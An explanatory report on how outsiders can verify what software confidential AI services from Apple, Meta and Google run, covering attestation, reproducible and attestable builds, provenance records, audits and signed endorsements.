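# Verifying what code a confidential AI service runs: endorsements, transparency logs and outside audits

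## What is being proved, and who is asking

A confidential AI service runs large models in a data centre on data that the operator, the company running the service, promises even its own staff cannot read. In the cases here, the operator also develops the service's software. In the usual example, someone using a messaging app taps a button to summarise two hundred unread messages in a group chat. The phone cannot run a model good enough to write the summary, so it encrypts the messages and sends them to a server, where a language model processes them and returns a paragraph. Until then the chat had end-to-end encryption, with only the participants' phones holding the keys. Now the messages are in readable form on a computer that the operator controls.

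Three large companies make this promise. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, when they need a larger model than the device can run. In its announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that nobody but the user would have access to the data, not even Apple or its staff with administrative access.

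WhatsApp's Private Processing followed in 2025. Its first uses were writing suggestions and summaries of unread messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, promises in its technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for Pixel phone features such as summaries of voice recordings. Yagnik (2025), a Google vice president, promised in *Private AI Compute* that the data stays accessible to the user and to no one else, "not even Google".

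Confidential AI services have spread quickly. Meta's Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its AI assistant, also runs on Private Processing, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is bringing the system to its glasses. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some PCC work would run on Google's machines. Apple now needs to know what software runs on another company's hardware, as its own users have needed to since 2024.

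### From a promise to a claim that can fail

Operators of ordinary cloud services have no evidence for such a promise, for reasons Apple gave in 2024. An operator may say that it does not log user data, but a later version of the software can start logging without anyone outside noticing. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over the servers, can record thousands of requests in full while engineers investigate a fault. Publishing the source code is not enough, because phones have had no common way to confirm that the server they connect to runs the published version.

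A phone cannot test the promise that nobody can read your messages, so engineers substitute a narrower claim, that the machine answering the request runs a binary built from source code someone has reviewed. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code. The privacy promise follows if the claim is true, the reviewer was right that the code neither keeps nor leaks messages, and the hardware's protections are not broken.

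Apple's requirement is slightly less demanding. Researchers must be able to verify that the software in production is "the same as the software they inspected". For much of PCC, that means inspecting a binary, because Apple promised to publish every production image but only some of the source code.

The claim also has to hold up against a dishonest operator. Meta puts malicious or compromised insiders first on its list of possible attackers, and some insiders can change the software. Evidence that depends on the operator's honesty gives no more assurance than the privacy policy already does.

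### Digests, signatures and sealed machines

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. The hash function SHA-256, for example, takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Flipping one bit in a disk image of several gigabytes changes its digest just as much. Nobody knows a practical method for making two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so two people can, for practical purposes, compare their files by reading the 64 characters to each other over the phone.

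A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer keeps a private key and gives out the matching public one. Suppose a developer signs the line "digest 2cf24dba… is version 14 of the summary server". Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that line, but not that the line is true. If somebody changes the 14 to a 15, the check fails.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who copies the server's memory therefore gets only encrypted data. WhatsApp's service and the front end of Google's both use confidential virtual machines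 (CVMs), which are whole virtual machines run as TEEs. Apple's original servers rely instead on the iPhone's security hardware.

People disagree about whether a TEE is an adequate substitute for end-to-end encryption. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that it is not, and contrast TEEs with the mathematical guarantees of encryption.

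Isolation alone is not enough, because a TEE protects a program from interference even if that program spies on users. Outsiders also need to know what software the operator put inside. The hardware therefore takes a digest of the software as it is loaded, called the measurement. On the AMD processors that run WhatsApp's service, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the first small file system and the command line that starts the kernel. Adding even one word to that command line, for example to switch on a debugging console, changes the measurement. Anything the measurement leaves out can change unnoticed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a gap in an early version of the system.

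In remote attestation, the TEE sends a report of its measurements, signed by the hardware, to a distant party that checks it. In a simple exchange, the phone sends a random number, and the server's processor signs a report containing that number and the measurement. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects, called the reference value. If they match, the phone sends the messages; otherwise, it closes the connection.

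### The chain, link by link

With those tools, the claim becomes a chain of six links. Each link rules out a different way of cheating, and the claim fails if any link breaks.

1. Source to binary: reviewers read source code, but machines run binaries. Someone who tampers with the build can plant a backdoor that appears nowhere in the code the reviewers read. This link shows that a binary with a given digest came from a given source.

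2. Binary to endorsement: an endorsement is a signed, time-limited statement by the developer that the binary with this digest has certain properties, for instance that it is fit for use in the service until a certain date. Without it a test build, or last year's release with its known holes, would pass as well as the current one.

3. Endorsement to trusted key: anybody can generate a key and sign anything. The verifier needs a list of the keys whose signatures count for this component, and it needs to have got that list from somewhere an attacker could not reach.

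4. Endorsement to public log: the developer holds the right key, and could use it to endorse a doctored binary meant for one journalist's phone. If devices accept only endorsements that appear in a public, append-only log, the developer can still do this, but not in secret.

5. Running machine to digest: everything up to this point concerns files and statements about files. None of it shows that a particular server loaded the endorsed binary this morning. For that the verifier needs a measurement from the hardware, delivered by remote attestation.

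6. Session key to machine: an impostor could fetch a genuine report from a genuine machine and pass it on as its own. The phone must therefore know that the key it is about to encrypt with belongs to the machine in the report. WhatsApp's design does this by putting a digest of the server's public key inside the report that the processor signs.

The first four links concern software releases, and people can examine them even months later. The last two concern one machine and one connection, and the phone has to check them before it sends anything.

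### Three kinds of checker

The user's device checks automatically on every connection. Apple designed its devices to encrypt requests only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log, and WhatsApp compares measurements with a log run by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. But the device can only compare digests and verify signatures. It cannot judge the program itself, and the code that does the checking comes from Apple, Meta or Google.

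An outside researcher works from public material: the log, whatever binaries and source the operator has released, and any tools that come with them. The main advantage is that the researcher needs nobody's approval to publish a finding. Operators vary a good deal in how much they provide. Apple offers its production images along with a Virtual Research Environment, which boots PCC software on an ordinary Mac. Meta releases binaries to "eligible researchers", so it keeps some say over who can examine them.

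Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a published ledger of binary digests and lists outside inspection of the attestation evidence as planned for later releases. A researcher can tell from a digest alone that a new binary has appeared, but not what it does.

The contracted auditor gets inside access on terms the operator agrees to. The security firm NCC Group audited Google's system. According to its *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September 2025, and Google supplied documentation, pointers into the code and a dedicated chat channel. Trail of Bits did similar work on WhatsApp's system before launch.

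Audits vary widely in what they examine, though. The quarterly reports that Apple commissions on PCC cover how it provisions and protects its servers, and the auditor expressly gives no opinion on the AI services. An audit also covers a past period, so a user in December learns only what was true in September unless something ties the audited code to today's servers.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) similarly divides reviewers by access into first-party reviewers, who work for the developer, third-party reviewers with exclusive access, and the community at large. It also separates access from independence, since an auditor with full access may still be paid by the developer. First-party review is valuable engineering work, but it cannot establish whether the developer is honest.

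Users do none of this checking, and they may not understand what it proves. In the same work's study of more than 800 non-experts, greater transparency made participants more comfortable sharing data, but many misunderstood what transparency meant. Adding one minute of explanation to the introductory video at least halved the rate of these misunderstandings.

### Provenance and safety

All six links in the chain concern provenance, meaning which code runs. None of them addresses whether that code is safe, so the easiest mistake to make about the chain is to treat it as proof that the code behaves well.

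Suppose an operator writes a server that copies every message to an advertising database. The operator publishes the source, builds the binary faithfully from it, endorses the binary, logs the endorsement and runs that binary in a genuine TEE. Every check on the user's phone succeeds, but the server still copies the messages. The only remaining protection is that somebody may read the source and report what it does.

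Accidental flaws get through as easily as deliberate ones. Sentry, a security firm, reported in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) that one of its researchers had used Apple's public research environment to find a serious flaw in PCC software. The discovery earned a $150,000 bounty. Publication did not prevent the flaw, but it let an outsider find it.

The chain can show that a server loaded the weights with a certain digest, but not that the model's output is accurate. For example, a summary the model writes may still get the messages wrong.

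With provenance, the operator cannot show reviewers a clean program while running another one on users' messages, and if the program turns out to be bad, there is a record of who endorsed it. A safety review without provenance does not establish that the reviewed program is the one running. Amazon's cloud division had outsiders audit Nitro, its system for isolating virtual machines, and published the findings. The *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* paper objects that those audits give no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors examined match the ones in production. Even if the auditors were right about everything they saw, a customer would not know whether the findings applied to the machine holding the customer's data.

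## From reviewed source code to the digest of a binary

Compilers, scripts and download tools turn source files into a binary, usually on a machine that no reviewer has seen. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which made network management software for companies and government agencies, intruders on the build server replaced a source file with an altered one while the build ran. The company's repository never changed, according to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025), and investigators discovered the tampering only when they examined the build machines.

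SolarWinds was a victim, but the operator of a confidential AI service may itself be the attacker.

Suppose the summary server's operator publishes its source as commit 4e7d. A commit is a snapshot of a source repository, identified by a digest. The build command is `cargo build --release --locked`, which compiles a Rust program using exactly the library versions named in a lock file. The operator endorses a binary whose digest begins 91c0. An auditor has read commit 4e7d, found no fault in it, and wants to know whether the binary was built from that source. The auditor can repeat the build, rely on a signed record from the service that ran the original build, or ask for a build that ran inside a TEE.

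### Repeating the build

If a build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it from the same source with the same tools gets a bit-identical binary. The auditor fetches commit 4e7d, installs the compiler version that the operator used, runs the build command and hashes the result. If the digest is 91c0, the same as the endorsed binary's, the auditor knows that the endorsed binary corresponds to the reviewed source without having to trust the operator's build server.

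Most builds do not work like this, because their output depends on the machine and time of the build. In C, the macro `__DATE__` inserts the build date into the program, and `__FILE__` can insert the source file's full path, so builds in two people's home directories can differ. The system call that lists a directory returns files in no guaranteed order, so a tool that processes them in that order may produce different output on a different disk. ZIP and TAR archives store timestamps and file owners. If a build runs tasks in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect the result.

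*Nix* (2026) describes these causes of mismatched builds. A different compiler version can also change the compiled instructions. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found packages that embedded the build machine's name or its number of available processor cores. Its automatic checks for such causes could explain the mismatch in only 19.7% of the packages whose differing builds it compared in detail.

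Signatures are harder to deal with than dates. Some firmware images contain a boot loader that the developer signs partway through the build. Many signature schemes need a fresh random number each time, because a predictable one can leak the private key, so two builds of the same source will differ even if nobody has tampered with either.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often an outsider can reproduce a TEE deployment's measurement from its source. They collected 115 deployments from a public list of open-source projects and from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. For only 27 of these had the developers published both the source and either a measurement or a release binary to compare a rebuild with. The researchers tried to build those 27 from the published instructions, computed the measurement of each build and compared it with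 the developers' value. Seven matched, and three more matched after the developers supplied missing details, for a total of ten out of 115, or 8.7%.

The missing details were mundane. Reproducing Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, which runs shared ledgers in TEEs, required the exact directory where the company's build server had compiled it. The instructions for Gramine, a tool that runs ordinary Linux programs inside a TEE, listed Ubuntu 22.04, but the developers had built the release on Debian 11 with particular compiler flags. Builds of the TEE versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB can never match, because each build generates a new certificate that the measurement covers.

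A failed match is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, because digests don't show how much two files differ, or where. Wilde and colleagues put extra effort into reproducing Mystikos, another tool for running Linux programs in TEEs. They recovered the original build path from the published binary and rebuilt with it, but the digests still didn't match. Changing the file system on the build disk changed the digest again, and they never found the full explanation.

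If the auditor's rebuild of commit 4e7d gives the digest d35b instead of 91c0, the cause could be a backdoor or a date embedded in the binary. If the auditor has the operator's binary, they can compare the two files byte by byte and perhaps show that only the date differs. Otherwise they have only the digest and must report that the link between source and binary remains unverified.

Images for serving AI models are among the hardest to reproduce from source. The measured image of a CVM contains a whole operating system, and a single non-deterministic part changes the measurement. The image also includes an inference engine and GPU libraries, some of which the chip vendor ships only as binaries. Model weights come from a training run that no outsider could afford to repeat, so a digest can identify the weights but cannot tie them to a source.

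One developer told Wilde and colleagues that the size of CVMs makes reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". They nonetheless found that four of the 14 commercial projects using AMD's CVM technology could be reproduced, compared with six of the 65 using Intel's older SGX, which isolates a single program. The difference could be due to chance. None of the four AMD projects was a language-model server.

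The choice of build tools seems to matter more. Bazel, Nix and Yocto are build systems that make developers fix every input in advance, usually by digest. Three of the seven commercial projects using them reproduced, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. These numbers are small, and a compiler can still behave differently on each run even when its inputs are fixed.

Making builds reproducible need not take a prohibitive amount of work. One interviewee's company assigned an employee to the problem for five or six weeks, and another interviewee put the effort at 5% to 10% of development time over the years. A company of Meta's size could manage either, although both projects may have been much smaller than Meta's. Large projects can also achieve reproducibility, but it can take years. Debian, a Linux distribution built by volunteers, needed twelve years to produce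 its first fully reproducible image, according to Hugenroth and colleagues.

### The finding on WhatsApp's images

When Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing in February 2025, it found that Meta had no reproducible builds and no verifiable list of the software in its images. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, the audit report (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), rates this finding, TOB-WAPI-18, as high severity. The images combined public CentOS Linux packages with binaries that Meta had compiled internally. The deployment process fetched a manually compiled bootloader from an internal storage bucket.

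The auditors describe how one employee could exploit this. A developer with access to the bucket replaces the bootloader with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte digest when it loads the rest of the system. The system behaves the same in tests. The developer makes the swap alongside a legitimate update, so colleagues expect the measurement to change, and they approve and publish the new one.

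The developer then prepares a malicious initial file system and keeps varying it until the first 4 bytes of its digest match those of the genuine one. That takes about four billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can manage. A machine started with the malicious files gives the developer full control and still passes as genuine, so phones send it their messages.

Meta's standard is that bad code in an image should eventually be discovered, because every image goes on the public record. Meta does not claim that bad code can never enter an image. The auditors accepted that standard but judged that the images failed to meet it, since a change like this one was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security engineers.

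They recommended that Meta build every component automatically from recorded source, and that publishing a digest require one engineer from each of two independent teams. In the long run, they wanted outsiders to be able to rebuild the images.

Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes in April and May 2025 and marked the finding "partially resolved". Meta now compiles the binaries in its images from version-controlled source or checks them against recorded digests. It also moved the machine that runs the language model to vLLM, an open-source inference engine. But the images were still not fully reproducible, and the auditors concluded that unaffiliated reviewers could not gain full assurance from the source code alone. Meta replied that it was working towards greater reproducibility and that its automatic build pipelines now verified "build provenance".

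### A signed record from the builder

A provenance statement is a signed record of how somebody built a binary. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from developer to user. Simplified, the statement for the summary server would look like this:

```
subject:               summary-server, SHA-256 91c0…
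buildType:             container-based build
externalParameters:    source commit 4e7d…, file with the build command
resolvedDependencies:  container image with the compiler, SHA-256 a6f2…
builder:               the build service that ran the command
```

SLSA's *Build* track grades how hard such a record is to fake. Level 1 requires only that a record exists, which helps to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, so that nobody can swap the binary afterwards without detection. Level 3 requires a hardened service that also resists tampering during the build. The container tool described in SLSA (2023) does this partly by generating the signed record in a separate, isolated job, so that malicious code in the build cannot rewrite the record of its own run.

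Even a Level 3 record can contain very little information about how a binary was built. The generic version identifies the repository and a workflow file, the script that drove the build. As SLSA (2023) points out, that script might have compiled the source or copied in a finished binary from somewhere else, and a verifier has to read it to find out.

Project Oak, Google's open-source effort on confidential computing, worked with the SLSA community on a container-based builder to close this gap. The developer supplies a file containing the build command and a container image, pinned by its digest, that holds the compiler and the rest of the build environment. The builder runs the command in that container and records both the command and the image.

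Software can then check the record. According to Google, Oak's developers use tools that compare the build command with a list of permitted terms before they endorse a release, so a command that calls an unknown program fails. The record also serves as a recipe for a rebuild, and the builder comes with a command that anyone could run at any time to repeat the build and compare digests. Project Oak's *Release Transparency for Confidential Computing*, from a code repository that the project archived in April 2024, says that Oak left this step out of its own release checks because rebuilding can be expensive.

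The auditor of the summary server can check the statement in seconds. If it has a valid signature and lists commit 4e7d, the expected command and binary 91c0, the build service attests that this source produced this binary. If it lists a different commit, the service is attesting to source nobody has reviewed. If it lists a different binary, it provides no evidence about 91c0. Stray timestamps in the binary don't affect this check, because the auditor isn't comparing two builds.

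All of this depends on trusting the builder. The first version of the SLSA specification defined provenance as a claim and stated that the builder "is trusted to have faithfully recorded" what it did. A malicious or compromised builder can sign a false provenance statement for a tampered binary, and the signature will still be valid.

It therefore matters who runs the builder. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* recommends someone unlikely to collude with the developer. Oak runs its builder on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, and runs a second one on Google Cloud. The second helps if an intruder gets into GitHub, but it adds no protection against a dishonest Google, so in that case the evidence depends on Microsoft. Similarly, provenance records from a pipeline that Meta controls can reassure Meta's security team about a rogue employee, but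 they give outsiders little protection against Meta.

### Building inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose replacing trust in the build service with trust in hardware. Each of their "attestable builds" runs in a fresh TEE started from a public, open-source image. Inside the TEE, a small program called the Enclave Client opens a sandbox, which limits what the code in it can access. The sandbox downloads the source and reports the source's digest to the Enclave Client before any of the project's own code runs. The Enclave Client accepts this digest only once.

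Once the build starts, the design treats everything in the sandbox as hostile. When the build finishes, the sandbox reports the digest of the binary. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement of the starting image and the digests of the source and the binary, and the service publishes that report in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because building software means running other people's scripts, and the hardware measures only what the machine loaded at the start. Without the sandbox, a malicious script running on the same machine could replace the recorded source digest with that of a harmless project.

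The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The researchers used it to compile the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, all without changing the source code. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds. Building all the test projects one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, or 14% longer. A more strictly isolated sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. Either delay would be easily manageable for operators who release a new image every few weeks.

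If the signed report contains 4e7d and 91c0, the auditor can conclude that a genuine TEE fetched the reviewed source and that the build produced the endorsed binary. The auditor doesn't need to rebuild the binary, so it doesn't matter if it contains timestamps that change with each build. If either value differs, the report is for a different build. The auditor must also recognise the measurement of the starting image, because a rigged image could report any source digest.

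That last condition requires evidence that the starting image came from public source. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the very first image reproducible, but leave that for later work. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a build tool from their company, Confidential.ai, with a reproducible image, so anyone can rebuild it and compute the measurement to expect. For each build, the tool writes an SLSA provenance statement and has the processor sign its digest. Outsiders need to reproduce only one image per version of the tool, instead of every release of every program built with it. However, Kettle does not yet have the inner sandbox.

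One must still trust the hardware maker and, to some extent, whoever houses the machine. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks, such as probing the memory bus, from the threats that Kettle resists, and an operator that builds its software on its own premises has the physical access such attacks need. For projects with reproducible builds, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same build in TEEs from several manufacturers and accepting the binary only if the digests agree. A false result would then require the TEEs from all of those manufacturers to fail.

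Attestable builds can also cover source code that the operator will not publish. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the builder hashes the private source and build settings separately, compiles the program and computes the binary's measurement. The hardware signs a digest of those three values, and the operator publishes the values with the signed report. A contracted auditor who has read the source can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. Everyone else learns that some source with that hash produced the binary, but must rely on the auditor for what the source contains.

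*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores how to prove which source code a binary came from without trusted hardware. The party that compiles the program would produce a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned a particular source into the binary, and others could check the proof without recompiling the program.

### Who does the reviewing

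Linking a binary to its source code is useful only if somebody reviews the source. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* defines three levels of transparency by who does the review. At Level 1, the developer's own staff review the code, sign an endorsement and put it in a public log. Outsiders can hold the developer accountable for the endorsement but cannot check whether it is true.

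Level 2 adds outside reviewers with exclusive access to the source. Each reviewer uses the provenance statement to rebuild the binary, or relies on a trusted builder, and then publishes a signed verdict. Level 3 makes the source public so anyone can do the same.

Outside review takes time, which is a problem when the developer needs to fix a security hole quickly. The framework lets the developer release the code first and include in the endorsement a signed promise of an outside review by a stated date. Users may then run unreviewed code for a while, but a developer who ships bad code knows that an outside reviewer is due to examine it.

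The framework's user study suggests that operators may get little credit from users for the highest level. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using imaginary assistant apps at each level. Among those who saw only a short explanation, Level 2 scored best, and public source code scored about the same as review by the developer's own staff. About 18% of this group believed that reviewers could see or tamper with users' personal data, which would make public review sound alarming. With a fuller explanation, three quarters of participants preferred Level 3 to Level 2.

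People's comfort with an imaginary app is weak evidence of what they will pay for, but Wilde and colleagues interviewed someone who sells reproducible software and reported something similar. The seller said that customers consider verification very important until they learn what it involves, and then accept a checkbox instead.

### After a perfect rebuild

Suppose the summary server's build is fully reproducible, and ten independent auditors all get the digest 91c0. The binary can still contain a backdoor if all ten used the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson described this attack in his Turing Award lecture. A malicious compiler inserts a backdoor when it compiles a chosen program, and when it compiles its own clean source, it inserts its malicious code into the new compiler. Reviewers therefore can't find the backdoor by reading the source of the program or the compiler.

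David Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. The checker then uses the result to compile the same source again and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the builds are deterministic and the suspect binary has no hidden code, the two are identical. The checker still has to find a second compiler without the same backdoor. The Bootstrappable Builds project instead tries to build modern systems from as little precompiled code as possible.

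Dependencies are a more common worry. The lock file in commit 4e7d might list two hundred outside libraries, and an auditor who has read the operator's code has probably not read those. Fixing each library by its digest guarantees that everyone compiles the same bytes, but those bytes could still be malicious. Arko and Asad say the same of their own tool, which can prove which packages went into a build but not that the packages are free of backdoors.

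The attack on XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, shows how this can happen. An attacker added a malicious build file to the release archive of XZ Utils, a compression package found on many Linux systems, but not to its public repository. People who read the repository could not see the file, while those who built from the archive compiled the backdoor. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attestable build of the archive would have forced the attacker to put the file in the repository, where a reviewer might have found it.

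Reviewers also miss severe flaws in open-source software with large communities, as they did with Heartbleed, Log4Shell and Shellshock. Shellshock was in Bash, a standard Unix command-line program, for about 25 years before anyone reported it, and every faithful rebuild in that time reproduced it.

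## Signed endorsements and the keysets that decide whose signature counts

Even after the auditor has confirmed that binary 91c0 was built from commit 4e7d, a phone needs an endorsement before it accepts the binary, because an old release with known vulnerabilities would pass the same check.

*Binary Transparency via Endorsements*, by Binder of Google DeepMind's Oak team, defines an endorsement as an in-toto statement that contains claims about a binary's properties and is valid for a limited period. In-toto is an open framework for verifiable claims about how software is produced. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which holds the signer's claims about those files. The developer signs the statement and records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log.

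Project Oak's *Claim Transparency*, from the repository that the project has since archived, sets out the fields. Simplified, an endorsement of the summary server would look like this:

```
subject:     summary-server, SHA-256 91c0…
claimType:   endorsement
issuedOn:    1 December 2026, 09:00
notBefore:   1 December 2026, 09:00
notAfter:    15 December 2026, 09:00
claimSpec:   output of a reproducible build of commit 4e7d…
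evidence:    provenance statement, SHA-256 c83e…
```

The developer's signature accompanies the statement. In the subject, only the digest matters, since anyone can name a file "summary-server". The claim type determines how software should read the fields after it. Oak's simplest endorsements leave `claimSpec` empty, and the claim type alone means that the developer endorses the binary for use. A fuller version could include the rules the developer used to check the provenance statement. Evidence is optional, and the format has no field for its strength.

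The expiry date also serves as a slow form of revocation. If a researcher finds a vulnerability in binary 91c0 on 5 December, the developer stops issuing endorsements for it, but phones keep accepting it for ten more days, until the current endorsement expires on 15 December. Oak's sample endorsement lasts 24 hours, which would cut that gap to a day at most. But the developer then has to sign a new endorsement every day, and a fault in the signing system can take the whole service down.

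Publishing a correction does not invalidate the earlier endorsement. Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements*, describe an endorser who declares that a device is trusted if its firmware has measurement H. After someone discovers a vulnerability, the endorser declares that a device with measurement H is untrusted. Both signatures are valid, and the endorser is in good standing throughout. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the statement itself needs a validity period, separate from that of the signer's key. In Oak's design, the phone also receives the endorsement when it connects to the summary server, so an attacker running the old binary would supply the old endorsement and leave out the correction.

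### Four checks, in order

A verifier holding an endorsement makes four checks, apart from confirming that the endorsement is in the public log.

1. Signature. The verifier checks the signature over the exact bytes of the statement, using a public key that it accepts for this component. Google's endorsements use the P-256 elliptic curve with SHA-256.
2. Digest. The phone compares the digest in the subject with the one in the server's attestation report. An auditor who has the binary can hash the file instead.
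3. Dates. The current time must fall between `notBefore` and `notAfter`.
4. Required claims. The verifier has a list of claims that must be present, and it refuses the endorsement if one is missing.

The verifier should check the signature first because, until it passes, an attacker may have written every other field. In *gce-tcb-verifier*, deeglaze admits that the format Google's cloud uses for signed firmware breaks this rule. The signing key's certificate is inside the signed document, so the verifier has to parse the document before it can check the signature. Anyone who can send the verifier a file could then exploit a bug in the parser. Google's cryptographers approved the format as secure, and its parser is heavily tested, but deeglaze still calls the choice bad practice.

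The third check depends on the verifier's clock being correct. An attacker who can set a phone's date back to 10 December can make an endorsement that expired on 15 December pass the check.

The fourth is easy to leave out without noticing. When NCC Group reviewed the procedure for Google's Private AI Compute in 2025, Oak's command-line tool checked the dates. But Google's demonstration data listed no required claims, so the tool didn't check for any. An endorsement without the necessary claims would have passed unless the auditor spotted the omission by reading the output.

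### Claims that somebody could refute

A valid signature on a claim does not prove that the claim is true, though it is easy to mistake it for proof. *Book.md*, an introduction to a way of analysing such systems called the claimant model, gives the example of a web browser, which accepts a site's certificate if a recognised certificate authority signed it. It notes that this check verifies the claim only if the authority is honest and secure. In the review comments collected under *Friendlier intro/discussion for the Claimant Model*, a reader asked for an example of disproving a certificate's claim. The writer replied that a day earlier they would have suggested checking the chain of signatures, but that this is the wrong answer and "the trap".

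This is why Binder calls for the claims in an endorsement to be falsifiable, meaning that there is "a clear process to empirically disprove them". A developer risks nothing by signing a claim that nobody could refute.

A developer might claim that binary 91c0 is the output of a reproducible build of commit 4e7d. Anyone with the source can test this by repeating the build with the stated tools. If the result is d35b, the claim is false whether the cause is a backdoor or an embedded date, because the developer claimed that the build was reproducible. *Use-case specific claimant models*, from Sigsum, a project that designs transparency logs, includes a claim of this kind. Sigsum expects independent rebuilders to test it but notes that no official body rules on the outcome. A publisher caught making a false claim loses only its reputation.

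Suppose the developer claims instead that the summary server respects its users' privacy. No experiment could force the developer to withdraw that claim. If a researcher showed that the server kept every message for thirty days, the developer could reply that keeping messages for that long still respects users' privacy.

Many useful claims fall in between. One of Oak's sample statements is "Oak trusted runtime does not store or log any parts of the incoming request". A line of code that writes a request to disk would refute it, but a reviewer who finds no such line has not proved it. Someone without the source may have to work from the binary, which is far harder. If the operator publishes neither, only people to whom the operator has given access can falsify the claim.

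Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* has a more doubtful example. Its imaginary phone maker, PhoneCo, claims that an update is functionally correct and has no known attack vectors, and a security company tests the claim by looking for malware. Finding malware would refute the claim, but the word "known" leaves unclear who must know of an attack vector, and when. A serious flaw discovered a year later would not refute the claim, since nobody knew of the flaw when PhoneCo signed. Sigsum's *claimant model thoughts* (2021) expresses doubt that a claim worded like this meets the model's own requirements.

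### How endorsements differ from provenance

Endorsements and provenance statements are both signed in-toto statements with a digest as the subject. A provenance statement records a past event, so it stays true and needs no expiry date. But an endorsement is a developer's judgement about the present, which can go out of date even if the binary doesn't change.

In Project Oak's design, the developer's tools check the provenance statement once, before the developer signs the endorsement, while the phone checks the endorsement each time it connects. The phone can therefore skip the provenance statement, provided the developer can be trusted to have checked it.

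The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses the word "endorsement" differently. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines an endorsement as a secure statement vouching for an attesting device's capabilities, such as its ability to sign its reports properly. The endorser is typically the manufacturer. AMD's certificate for the signing key inside one of its processors is an endorsement in this sense.

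Thaler and colleagues explain why endorsements are a separate category. Each layer of a machine can measure the layer above it, but the bottom layer has no layer below to measure it, so an outside party has to vouch for it. In this vocabulary, the expected digest of a program is a reference value, so most of what Oak calls an endorsement would count as a signed reference value with an expiry date. Participants on an IETF community page have debated whether a reference value is just a special case of an endorsement. Here, "endorsement" has Oak's meaning.

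### Firmware that Google signs and outsiders cannot rebuild

The format doesn't require a developer to show where a binary came from. For example, Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines all start from firmware that Google builds from its own version of an open-source project, and Google signs a "launch endorsement" for each release.

A customer can check that endorsement without Google's permission. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, the customer first takes the 384-bit measurement from the processor's attestation report and uses it as the file name to download the endorsement from a storage bucket. The customer then checks the signature against Google's root certificate and looks for the measurement among the signed values. One release has many valid measurements because they depend on the number of virtual processors on AMD machines and the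 amount of memory on Intel ones. The endorsement also contains the firmware file's digest, so the customer can download the file, hash it and compare the two digests.

This establishes that the machine started with firmware that Google signed. It doesn't show which source code the firmware came from. The endorsement includes the number of the source change that Google built from, but it helps only people who can look it up in Google's repository.

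In the Google Cloud Community thread *Open source OVMF binaries*, a user asked whether Google published the firmware source in a form that outsiders could reproduce, ideally byte for byte. The person who replied said "Not currently," warned that even a reproducible build could stop being reproducible whenever the upstream code or build tools changed, and said they would like to offer at least SLSA provenance. The reply is undated, but the position seems to be the same today. Google Cloud's current instructions link to sample code for deriving the measurements from a firmware file, but they contain no source commit, build recipe or provenance statement. Outsiders can therefore disassemble the binary and check that it produces the expected measurements, but they can't verify what source it was built from.

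The customer on the forum objected that confidential computing was supposed to shift trust from the cloud company to the hardware maker, which doesn't really happen if customers must take the firmware on faith. The reply was that signed releases have at least gone through Google's qualification and governance procedures, and are "not one-offs that could be construed as a targeted attack".

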